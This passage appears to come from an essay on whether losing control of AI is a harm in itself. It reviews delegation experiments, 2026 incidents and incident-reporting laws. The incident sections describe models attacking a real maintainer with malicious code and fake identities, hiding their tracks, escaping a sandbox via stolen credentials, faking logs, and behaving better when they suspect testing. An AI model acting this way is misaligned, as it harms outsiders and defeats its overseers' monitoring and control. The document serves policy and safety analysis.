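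*Controllable Complementarity* (2025) comes closer to separating control from results. In its experiment, 116 people recruited online played a game in which they delivered dishes with an AI partner for a bonus. They tried a partner whose behaviour they could adjust, one with fixed settings and one with hidden settings. A statistical model that adjusted for people's scores with each partner predicted that most choices would go to the adjustable one. But participants also judged that partner more predictable and more effective, so many may have chosen it because they expected to do better with it.

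*Delegating in the Age of AI* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2025) reports two experiments, one about hiring and one about forecasting, in which participants could delegate decisions to an AI agent or a human one. Participants delegated too little to either, even after learning that both performed better than they did, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI agent. If distrust of AI had been the main obstacle, they should have preferred the human. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf think the reluctance comes more from a general wish to decide for oneself.

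How much people want a say also depends on the decision. *Beyond algorithm aversion* (2025) describes three experiments in which a total of 841 participants weighed keeping a say against getting a better outcome in financial and romantic matters. Both considerations affected their choices, but by different amounts in different contexts.

The amount people would pay for automation also varies by area of life, though the figures are hard to interpret. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey on AI agents in everyday life and work, found a median of $8.99 a month for help at work, $5 for personal finance and for physical health, and $2 for mental health and emotional support. The $2 figure may mean that people want to keep their emotional lives to themselves, or only that they think an AI agent would be bad at helping. People who trusted AI more were more likely to pay something,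 but trust didn't significantly affect how much they would pay.

In all these studies, the person giving up the decision chose whether to do so. Losing control of an AI system also affects people who had no such choice, and *Delegation to Humans and Algorithms in Financial Decision Making* (2026) describes an experiment that included people in that position. Lenders could decide for themselves whether to trust a borrower or delegate the decision, and they were more willing to delegate to an algorithm than to a person. Borrowers, however, were less likely to repay after a lender had delegated, and the drop was larger when an algorithm had decided, although the money at stake was the same. But the borrowers complained that the lender had made no effort, so they were objecting to neglect rather than to being ruled by a machine.

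### When an AI system takes charge

Banks (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, asked 28 people who were not AI experts what they considered bad behaviour by an AI system. A few raised loss of control before seeing any examples, mentioning systems that might take over the world or train themselves without human direction. Banks then showed everyone seven invented conversations and asked whether the AI's behaviour in each was good or bad, moral or immoral, and why.

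In one conversation, a worker asks for some leisure activity. The AI system decides that the worker is behind schedule and blocks everything on the computer except work for 48 hours. When the worker protests, it refuses to give way and threatens further restrictions. Twenty-one of the 28 participants called this bad behaviour, and the other seven had mixed or unclear views. One participant compared the system to a baby monitor "with a stick". The most common complaint was domination, Banks's category for forcing the worker to do things, removing rights and taking over the role of a manager or nanny.

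Many participants said their judgment depended on whether the worker had asked for the restrictions or a manager had approved them. The worker's request would matter on Pettit's later account, because interference that people control does not dominate them. A manager's approval is less obviously an excuse, because an employer can also have unchecked power over a worker.

In another conversation, an AI system bypasses a military commander and sends its analysis directly to more senior officers. Twenty participants thought this was bad, most often because the system had acted without permission. Five had mixed views, mainly because they thought the system was concerned with safety and was probably right to act, even against the rules. Those five were judging the disobedience at least partly by its likely results.

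These answers show that ordinary people readily object to an AI system that takes charge, but not that they object to lost control as such. The system in the first conversation not only had power over the worker but used it rudely, and the worker lost two days of leisure. More participants objected to a system that gave illogical advice about writing a paper (25 out of 28) than to domination. The sample was also small and underrepresented conservatives, and Banks sorted the answers alone.

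### From a preference to a harm

Even if most people want control for its own sake, it doesn't follow that losing it harms them. Some people would pay to avoid having a neighbour of another religion, but hardly anyone thinks the neighbour harms them by moving in. Going against someone's preference harms them only if they have a legitimate interest in what they prefer, and no experiment can establish that they do. Philosophers who think people have such an interest in controlling AI systems have to argue for it, as Sparrow and Krook do.

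The experiments can still support part of the argument by showing that at least some people want control for more than its results. Bartling and colleagues kept the results the same, and people still wanted to decide. They differ in this from Bowen's skier, who wanted snow only so that he could ski. On an account such as Finkelstein's, which counts frustrated preferences as a loss of welfare, such people could be worse off without control even if everything else went well.

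That conclusion is weaker if people were paying for the enjoyment of deciding, because enjoyment is a consequence of deciding. A supporter of the consequence view can add lost enjoyment to the list of harms. Wanting that enjoyment differs from wanting control itself in case A if nobody knows that the agent is out of control. Nobody loses any enjoyment during those hours, but people who want control itself are not getting what they want. The experiments can't show which one people wanted, because the participants always knew whether they were in control.

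The small premium also counts against Krook's claim that no reward could compensate for lost autonomy. Participants accepted modest compensation, and some wanted none. But they gave up one decision in an afternoon, while Krook was writing about people's authority over their whole lives.

Losing control of an AI system could be a harm in itself even if people didn't care about control. Someone brought up under a kindly dictator may never wish for a vote, and Pettit would still call her unfree. Surveys could show that few people share this view, which would matter to a government deciding what to regulate, but they couldn't refute it.

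### From a few dollars to humanity's future

The experiments involve small sums and brief losses of control. Participants agreed to take part and returned to their ordinary lives afterwards, whatever control they had given up. Bartling and colleagues found that people valued deciding more when the stakes were higher, and Ferreira and colleagues also found a premium after doubling the payoffs. But doubling a payment of a few euros is weak evidence of how people would value control over their country or their species. They might want it far more, because so much depends on it, or they might be glad to leave such frightening decisions to something more competent.

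Laboratory choices also differ from decisions about AI in who makes them. If Ferreira and colleagues are right, people pay to carry out their own decisions. But almost nobody makes their own decisions about a powerful AI system, because its developer or a government decides for them. When such a system escapes control, most people lose a share in a collective power, which may have little to do with wanting to pick one's own project in a laboratory. Dislike of interference might apply better to AI, since people can resent a power over them even if they never had any power themselves.

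Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues (2025), in *Freedom counts*, asked 4,902 people in ten countries to compare sets of options for others, with nothing to gain themselves. An overwhelming majority gave freedom some value of its own. Most also ranked the sets by rules based on size, similar to Pattanaik and Xu's counting rule. The survey is better evidence than the laboratory games that people think choice matters for everyone, including those who would not be the ones deciding. But an off-switch for a system that affects everybody is a single option that people share, and they might be willing to give it up for a larger set of personal options.

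Participants in these experiments were not asked directly whether a world run by AI would be bad even if it went well. Their answers would be hard to interpret, because many people would not believe that such a world would keep going well, even if told to assume it. Owens and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by asking participants for their estimates before offering them the bets. A survey could likewise ask people first how likely they think an AI-run world is to go wrong, and then how large its promised benefits would have to be for them to accept it. If people who thought disaster almost impossible still demanded far larger benefits than the remaining risk could justify, they would be valuing control for its own sake.

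## Incidents and usage data where control weakened and nobody was hurt

Participants in the laboratory games knew when they were handing over a decision, but people affected by a real AI system may not know that it exists. In July 2026 a model made by Anthropic spent about three days trying to trick strangers into accepting malicious code, and the people testing it didn't notice until the last day. As far as anyone knows, nobody was hurt, so this is about as close as real events have come to case A.

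### A test that reached real people

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was measuring how well seven models could break into simulated computer networks and find a protected piece of data. According to its *Incident Report*, the testers had given the models internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour, to see the most the models could do. They had not specifically told the models to leave outsiders alone.

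In 10 of the 122 runs, a model took action against real people or organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst run, Mythos 5 picked a real open-source project unrelated to the test and submitted a malicious change to its code. It then invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. When someone challenged the change in public, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. One agent left public notes offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left.

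The maintainer refused the change. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. On the morning of 28 July the institute's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine, and they stopped every run within an hour of the alert. They later worked with the code-hosting site GitHub to clean up what the agent had left and notify the users it had contacted.

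The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, though it says that some actions had a limited effect and that in several cases only human vigilance prevented a worse outcome. It also found that in some runs its own faulty instructions had led Mythos 5 to treat going beyond the test as the only way to solve the task. But the model sometimes behaved the same way when the instructions were correct.

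### Oversight failed before control did

It is debatable whether anyone lost control of Mythos 5. The model did not break out of its test environment, and the testers could shut it down at any time. It did not disobey an order to leave the maintainer alone, because nobody had given one. Under the EU code's definition, the strongest argument that the testers lost control is that they could not *reliably direct* the model, and later experiments give this some support.

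In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at the institute (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation. On long tasks, a model periodically summarises its earlier work and continues from the summary. The researchers edited this summary just before the attack, adding up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays with every clarification in place. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays. This 12 per cent failure rate makes the order unreliable, although it might work better in the model's instructions, where testers would normally put it.

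The institute clearly lacked human oversight in July, because nobody was watching the runs as they happened. It had a working off-switch throughout, but for about three days it didn't know it had a reason to use it. As in the handover example, an off-switch is worth much less to people who don't find out in time that they need it. Someone who holds the option-value view should therefore treat the failure of oversight as a loss in its own right, even if control in the strict sense survived.

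### What the institute and Anthropic called it

Both organisations have described the incident more than once, using different words for what was bad about it. In August the institute called it serious because the behaviour was "possible, sustained, and new", and reported that investigators had found no evidence of harm. In October, UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) went slightly further, stating that the incident caused no harm. It still called the incident serious, and blamed it partly on a failure of alignment, which it takes to include respecting the limits people have set for a model.

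Anthropic's language became harsher over time. Its first statement, in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), called for a broader conversation about how to test capable agents safely. By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed this and other incidents to poor operational security and two faults in its models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harmful things for a narrow task. In October, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reported that in 9 of 43 runs Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that "impacted real people and organizations". The company also called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes that phrase alongside the institute's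 finding of no harm.

The word "unsanctioned", which both organisations use, comes closest to the intrinsic view. An employee who signs a contract without permission has done something wrong even if the contract makes money. But Mythos 5 overstepped the testers' authority to decide what the test covered, and that isn't obviously a harm to anyone else. "Dishonesty" is a complaint about how the model treated people, and it would apply equally to a model under perfect control, since a company can order an obedient chatbot to lie. The institute's warnings about more capable models concern risk. Neither organisation says that losing control was itself the harm, but both thought an event could be serious without any damage.

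### Did anyone wrong the maintainer?

Suppose a caller pretends to be from an old man's bank, and the man hangs up. He has lost only a minute, but he can fairly say that the caller wronged him. The maintainer was in much the same position, because several invented people had pressed them to approve code that could have hurt others. If a human had done this, hardly anyone would deny that it wronged the maintainer, even though the maintainer was not injured.

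It is less clear whether Mythos 5 can wrong anyone. It often wrote in its reasoning that the maintainer was simulated, and a person who sincerely believed that would have a partial excuse. But Järviniemi and colleagues found that its reasons for thinking so were often bad. For instance, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers keep such files. When the researchers asked it directly, it often answered that an attack would harm a real person, yet it attacked anyway in the same circumstances. The researchers call this motivated reasoning, probably to finish the task. A human who reasoned like this would be to blame for it, but the experiments can't establish whether a model can be to blame for anything.

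A case against the institute is easier to make, because it consists of people. The institute admits that its choices "to some degree" enabled the behaviour, and that it was too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved. Like the residents of Chandler who shared their streets with self-driving cars, the maintainer had no say in a test that put them at risk. On Maheshwari and Nyholm's account, that could be a moral harm, and even someone who rejects the account could call it careless treatment of a bystander.

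But neither of these wrongs depends on a loss of control. If the institute had ordered Mythos 5 to deceive the maintainer, it would have had more control over the model and wronged the maintainer more seriously. The model didn't dominate the maintainer either, since the maintainer could refuse the change and did.

The same is true of four other incidents, in which Claude models got into real systems belonging to third parties. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The owners of those systems can object to the intrusion whether or not it caused damage, but they could make the same objection to an intruder acting on orders.

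### Disempowerment in ordinary conversations

People can also give AI systems influence over their lives without any incident. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs of this, using a tool that analyses conversations without showing researchers the raw text. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic.

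They define a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments don't reflect her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. Suppose a woman who cares about a forest asks an AI assistant to write her comment on a plan to clear it. If the assistant persuades her that the forest is scrubland, she has a false belief. If it pressures her into putting the economy first, that judgment doesn't reflect her values. And if she sends a comment that misstates her position, her action doesn't fit her values.

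Sharma and colleagues mostly rated each conversation's *potential* to disempower the user, because a transcript rarely shows what the person later believed or did. Their figures are therefore closer to a measure of hazard than of harm. The most common severe form, the potential to distort someone's view of reality, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, which the researchers treat as a risk factor for disempowerment rather than a form of it. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the cause is uncertain.

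Users generally didn't object. Conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Some users asked for complete scripts for romantic messages and apparently sent them word for word. Others called the assistant "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. But people rated conversations at the time, and some regretted the results later. A few who had sent messages drafted by the AI said things like "it wasn't me". Their complaint seems to be more about who had really written the message than about how it was received, which fits Ferreira and colleagues' finding that people want to carry out their own decisions.

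None of this is loss of control over a system. The assistant that writes a love letter on request is doing what its user asked, and she can close the window whenever she likes. Sharma and colleagues say that their definition concerns what happens to people, not what they are able to do, and that deferring to someone need not be disempowering. By their definition, even a prisoner can be empowered if he understands his situation and acts on his own values. So the people in case C might not be disempowered, even though they cannot correct the system that protects them. In case A, an agent was out of control for six hours without distorting anyone's beliefs or choices.

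The two kinds of loss could still be connected. Sharma and colleagues suggest that teams of people and AI assistants might outcompete people working alone while expressing human values less faithfully, which could lead towards the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. That loss would be more permanent and affect whole institutions, but a count of conversations can't show that it has begun.

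### Incident criteria and events without damage

Rules that call for a response only after damage occurs will miss many of these events. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, drew up eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response and tried them on ten incidents.

The criteria work like a flowchart. The first steps are to check whether AI helped cause the incident and whether the incident falls within scope. The next is to check whether it is one of a few events that need immediate escalation even if no harm has occurred: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights (the files that make up the trained model), and loss of control by the developer. Later steps are to group incidents with a common cause, assess the kind and severity of harm, and determine whether the problem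 crosses borders or does permanent damage that affects other countries. The last step is to look for near misses that reveal a failure which could happen elsewhere.

| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate (countries need to coordinate) | State-sponsored cyber-espionage; mass production of sexual deepfakes; psychological harm from talking to AI; a Russian-funded influence campaign; poisoning of AI training data |
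| Alert (share information or offer support) | Exposed database on a platform for AI agents; strategic misalignment by an autonomous agent |
| Discard (no international response) | Alleged ricin plot; military AI targeting; failure to pass on a credible warning |

The criteria flagged some events that did little or no damage, but not all of them. The exposed database did only minor or moderate harm but could have done far more, and the near-miss step flagged it. The autonomous agent, the test's example of loss of control, also got only an alert. Under the framework's rules, it would have gone straight to escalation if it had counted as loss of developer control, so an agent can evidently pursue the wrong goals without meeting that condition. The criteria excluded the alleged ricin plot, although it was also a near miss. That doesn't necessarily mean the plot was trivial, since one country's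 police may be able to deal with a poisoner.

The July test would probably get an alert under these rules. The institute could still stop the model, and nobody was hurt, but the attack narrowly failed and other models might try the same thing.

Gomez and colleagues criticise rules that require confirmed harm, as most statutory triggers do. They think early escalation makes sense when there is little time to intervene, when severe and irreversible harm is otherwise likely, and when nobody can see both the danger and the damage it leads to. Their model is the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report even one case of smallpox. A supporter of the consequence view could accept all these reasons, because putting loss of control on a list for automatic escalation doesn't imply that it is a harm in itself.

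The step that groups incidents shows more clearly how the views differ. One deepfake may do moderate harm, but the system in this case produced about 6,700 an hour at its peak, so the combined harm was severe. If a hundred agents each ignore a stop command and do no damage, there is no realised harm to add up on the consequence view, although there is plenty of evidence about risk. On the intrinsic view, the hundred losses of control might themselves add up to something serious.

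Gomez and colleagues also identify "standing conditions", ongoing harms across a large population with no particular moment when they begin. They suggest monitoring these as banks monitor fraud, and acting when the rate changes abnormally. One of their examples is the disempowerment that Sharma and colleagues measured. But Gomez and colleagues define standing conditions as harms that have already happened, and most of what Sharma and colleagues counted was potential disempowerment. Counting it as realised harm assumes that a risk is itself a harm, which is the point in dispute.

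### Do harmless events predict harmful ones?

On the consequence view, a harmless event like the July test is serious only if such events are linked to later damage. The best review of the general evidence is cautious. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) examined 19 studies of models available up to mid-2025. They define loss of control as developers no longer being able to predict or steer a system reliably, and look mainly at systems that might seek power. They checked whether each study measured what it was supposed to, whether it measured all of it, and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory.

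Uuk and colleagues judged loss of control "weakly plausible", a rating of the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. They gave the same rating to six of the eight properties they considered, including strategic deception and self-preservation. The evidence that AI systems can copy themselves without help was contradictory, and the evidence on whether they understand their own situation leaned slightly towards no. No study scored highly on whether its results would hold in the real world. Uuk and colleagues doubt that any responsible study of the most dangerous abilities could score highly, since nobody should let a model loose to see what it does.

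The July test had some of that missing realism by accident, because the model was on the real internet and dealing with a real person. The model was also newer than any in the review. But it was running without its usual filters, on a kind of task likely to prompt attacks. To check whether the behaviour was a fluke, Järviniemi and colleagues therefore put eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

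| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
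| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The attack was not a chance result, at least for Mythos 5. The reasons for stopping are also worrying, because a model that stops only when it can't create an account may not stop once it can create one. For this reason, GPT-5.5's record is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, even though GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver the code.

The low figures for Anthropic's newer models are harder to interpret. Those models suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test, so they may have behaved well because they thought someone was checking. Their suspicion also makes the review's doubts about whether models understand their situation look out of date. GPT-6 Astra's figure, by contrast, may be too high. In 89 per cent of its runs it wrote, correctly, that the results it was getting were fabricated, and it might hold back if it believed the targets were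 real.

These experiments show that the same behaviour recurs in similar conditions, but neither they nor the review shows how often harmless episodes lead to harmful ones. To find out, someone would need to record both kinds of event in ordinary use over several years, as aviation authorities do with near misses and crashes. Even then the link could be hard to detect, because people respond to near misses. The institute has since begun restricting internet access in its hacking tests and building monitoring that can block a model mid-run. The July incident gave people reason to think such models were more dangerous than previously supposed, but it may also have made the next attack less likely to succeed.

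## Laws and court rulings on loss of control when nobody is hurt

Legislators who require AI companies to report dangerous events have to decide whether a company must report losing control of a model when nobody was hurt. Judges have had to decide whether to award compensation when people sue a company for losing control of their personal data, even though nobody has misused it. Both groups had to take a position on losses that leave no visible damage, though neither set out to settle whether control has value for its own sake.

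### California's injury requirement

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies that train "frontier models", which it defines by the amount of computing power that goes into them. These companies must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds of incident:

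- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or removal, that "results in death or bodily injury"
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury"
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk"

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model "evading the control" of its developer or user. The law therefore treats losing control as one way for a catastrophe to happen, and makes it reportable in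 its own right only when somebody is hurt.

The developer in case A would not have to report a loss of control, because nobody was injured when its agent copied itself and ignored a stop command. The deception clause requires evidence of danger, but no injury. If the agent had sent its developer false logs to hide the copying, and this showed that a catastrophe was materially more likely, the developer would have to report it.

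As a result, a developer may have to report a model that secretly disobeys but not one that openly disobeys. This makes some sense, because engineers who can see a model ignoring them can at least try to respond, but an agent that openly refuses to stop might be just as strong a warning. The clause also covers only deception of the developer, so it would not cover Mythos 5's use of invented people to fool an outsider in the UK AI Security Institute's July test.

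Earlier drafts of the bill were broader. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the July 2025 version covered any unauthorised access to model weights and any deception of the developer outside a test designed to elicit it, even without injury or increased risk. Loss of control already had to cause some damage, but "damage to rights in money or property" was enough. Under that wording, the developer in case A might have had to report the episode because it spent $20,000 on an investigation.

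Legislators had narrowed the bill by September "to address opposition concerns", according to a later analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. One change limited some kinds of incident "to those that actually result in harm". The injury requirement is therefore partly the result of bargaining, so it is weak evidence that California's legislators thought a loss of control that injures nobody is not a harm.

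The same bargaining removed protection for control itself. SB 1047, an earlier bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. In July 2025 the committee proposed a milder rule for SB 53, which would have required developers only to disclose whether they could. The enacted law has neither rule. Someone who holds the option-value view would want a shutdown requirement because it preserves the option of shutting a model down before anyone knows whether they will need it, but someone who cares only about consequences could want it just as much.

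SB 53 addresses loss of control before anyone is hurt, but as a risk that companies must manage. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish how they assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model will evade oversight. They must also send summaries of these assessments to the state, normally every three months.

### The Hugging Face hack

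The law had its first serious test within months. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability in the summer of 2026, with the usual safety filters switched off. The models were in an isolated environment whose only link to the outside was a service that fetched software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They reasoned that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, might have the answers to their test, and used stolen credentials to break into its systems. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 automated actions before it shut the attack down.

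Unlike case A, this event did some harm, since a company had intruders in its production systems. But a company can't suffer bodily injury. Mission Local reported that an official from the Office of Emergency Services said at a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The public learned about the hack because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it.

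Another reason, according to KQED, is that the law excludes safety evaluations like the one OpenAI was running. But the exclusion appears only in the statute's deception clause, and it covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking, which isn't the same as deceiving OpenAI. Mission Local reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. If the agents did this to get past OpenAI's monitoring, and if it showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, the deception clause might apply. The state official gave his opinion before METR published its findings in late August.

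OpenAI then asked for a stricter law. According to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, the company wants SB 53 to cover models still in training or testing, and to include conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information. The word "could" means the law would cover such conduct even if it caused no damage. But the proposal protects outsiders' confidential information rather than the developer's control over its model, so it would still not cover an agent that ignored every command but stayed on its developer's own machines.

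Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced a broader bill on 7 December 2026. According to her office's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), the bill would make developers report events like that summer's loss-of-control incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. It would also let state officials issue emergency orders to contain an incident. Her office says it is unclear whether any incident of the past year met the existing threshold, a more cautious answer than the official gave in August.

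### New York's two definitions

New York's legislators started with a definition that didn't require an injury. The original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), gave developers 72 hours to report a "safety incident". That meant either a critical harm, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damages, or one of several lesser events that provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The lesser events included:

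- a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user"
- the theft, unauthorised use or "escape" of its weights
- a critical failure of the technical or administrative controls on it

Case A would fit this list well because the agent acted without a request, the stop command failed, and the weights escaped if the agent included them when it copied itself. The agent's developer could still argue that an agent sitting idle for six hours is poor evidence that a hundred people are more likely to die, but couldn't avoid reporting just because nobody was hurt.

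Governor Kathy Hochul signed this version in December 2025 on condition that legislators would amend it, and she signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. According to a summary by the law firm Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), most of the changes bring the act into line with SB 53, and the new version takes effect in January 2027. The amendment, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the old article and copies California's four kinds of incident, including "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". It keeps the 72-hour deadline. A broader rule may still be possible, since Cooley notes that the new regulator may consider additional reporting requirements.

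The original wording made an escape reportable because of what it revealed about the chance of mass death, so an escape that revealed no such chance would not have had to be reported. Someone who holds the consequence view could have written either version, so the amendment is not a change from one theory of harm to another. Under the amendment, New York will collect less evidence, and will collect much of it later.

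Illinois has passed a frontier AI law as well, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and its law also provides for incident reporting.

### Bills in Congress

The United States has no federal law of this kind, but one Senate bill would define loss of control almost entirely without reference to harm. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would create a federal programme to test advanced AI systems for "adverse" incidents, including loss-of-control scenarios. The bill defines these by behaviours such as acting against the instructions of designers or operators, changing safety constraints without permission, pursuing goals that nobody intended, and subverting oversight or shutdown. Only a final catch-all for other unpredictable behaviour refers to harm.

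Under a definition based on behaviour, Case A would qualify as soon as the agent ignored the stop command. But a chatbot that writes 600 words when its operator's rules allow 500 might qualify too. The definition therefore has to specify which disobedience matters. The obvious way is to ask what the disobedience could lead to, but that would make the definition depend on consequences again. The alternative is to limit the definition to behaviour that prevents people from correcting or stopping the system, which is close to how the EU's code of practice defines loss of control.

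More recent proposals would give officials power to act before anyone is hurt. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three of them, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, none of which is law. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which is close to liability for losing control. But it would still require a third party with a complaint, so an agent that escaped and did nothing to anyone would be a matter for the regulator rather than a court.

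### Incidents and hazards in Europe

Under the EU's AI Act, companies that provide high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, must report serious incidents to the authorities. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system's malfunction, or another incident involving it, directly or indirectly leads to any of these results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
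- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of obligations under EU law "intended to protect fundamental rights"
- serious harm to property or the environment

The rights clause doesn't require physical or financial damage. If a hiring system rejects women for being women, that can be a serious incident even if every rejected applicant finds a better job the next day. The definition is broader than California's in this respect, since it counts a rights violation as a result in itself.

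It is less clear whether losing control of a system could violate such an obligation. The more natural reading is that a violation requires actual harm to somebody's rights, for instance to privacy or equal treatment. But Article 14 of the act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them and interrupt them with a stop button or something similar, in order to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A lawyer could therefore argue that a system that ignores its stop button puts its provider in breach of an obligation intended to protect fundamental rights, and that every such failure is a serious incident. On that reading, though, almost any breach of the act's safety requirements would qualify, and the other three items on the list would be almost redundant.

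These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing most of the rules for high-risk systems, in some cases until August 2028. Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models have separately had to report serious incidents since August 2025, and the EU's code of practice sets out how its signatories should do so. The deadlines depend on the result: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Signatories also have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, a category that includes a model copying its own weights out of the company's systems.

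This is the only part of the European rules that clearly covers something like case A. If the agent took its weights to the unapproved server, its developer would probably have five days to report it, even if nobody was hurt. If the agent only ignored the stop command, the reporting deadlines wouldn't obviously apply, even though loss of control is one of the risks the code addresses.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) avoids the difficulty by defining two terms. Under definitions it published in 2024, an AI *incident* is an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm, which includes violations of human rights as well as injury and damage. An AI *hazard* is an event that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident". Case A is a hazard rather than an incident, because loss of control is not itself one of the listed harms. The OECD therefore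 assumes the consequence view, with an allowance for violated rights. This doesn't mean that officials should ignore hazards, and the definitions include a category of serious hazards, which could lead to serious incidents or disasters.

Applied to a developer that each text covers, the definitions give these results for case A:

| Text | When losing control counts | Case A |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | It injures or kills someone, or the model deceives its developer in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Not reportable, unless the agent hid what it was doing |
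| Original RAISE Act | A listed event is evidence of an increased risk of critical harm | Probably reportable |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | The system behaves in one of the listed ways | Counts |
| EU AI Act | It leads to death, serious damage or a violation of rights | Probably not reportable |
| EU code of practice | As above, or the model copies out its weights | Reportable if the weights left |
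| OECD definitions | It could plausibly lead to harm | A hazard, not an incident |

### Why a reporting rule is not a theory of harm

Banks in the United States must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. Nobody thinks a restaurant owner harms anyone by depositing a good weekend's takings. The government wants the reports because a few of the people who handle that much cash are laundering it. The rule also leaves out many harms, since a bank doesn't have to file a report when it gives a customer bad advice.

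Rules on reporting AI incidents don't necessarily show whether legislators consider loss of control a harm in itself. According to the findings at the start of SB 53, reporting should keep the authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describes the law as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy. For that purpose, the best events to report are the most informative ones, and a near miss can be more informative than an injury. Legislators could therefore sensibly require reports of lost control even if they thought it harmed nobody. They might also leave it out despite thinking it a grave wrong, because the term is vague or because officials couldn't cope with the number of reports.

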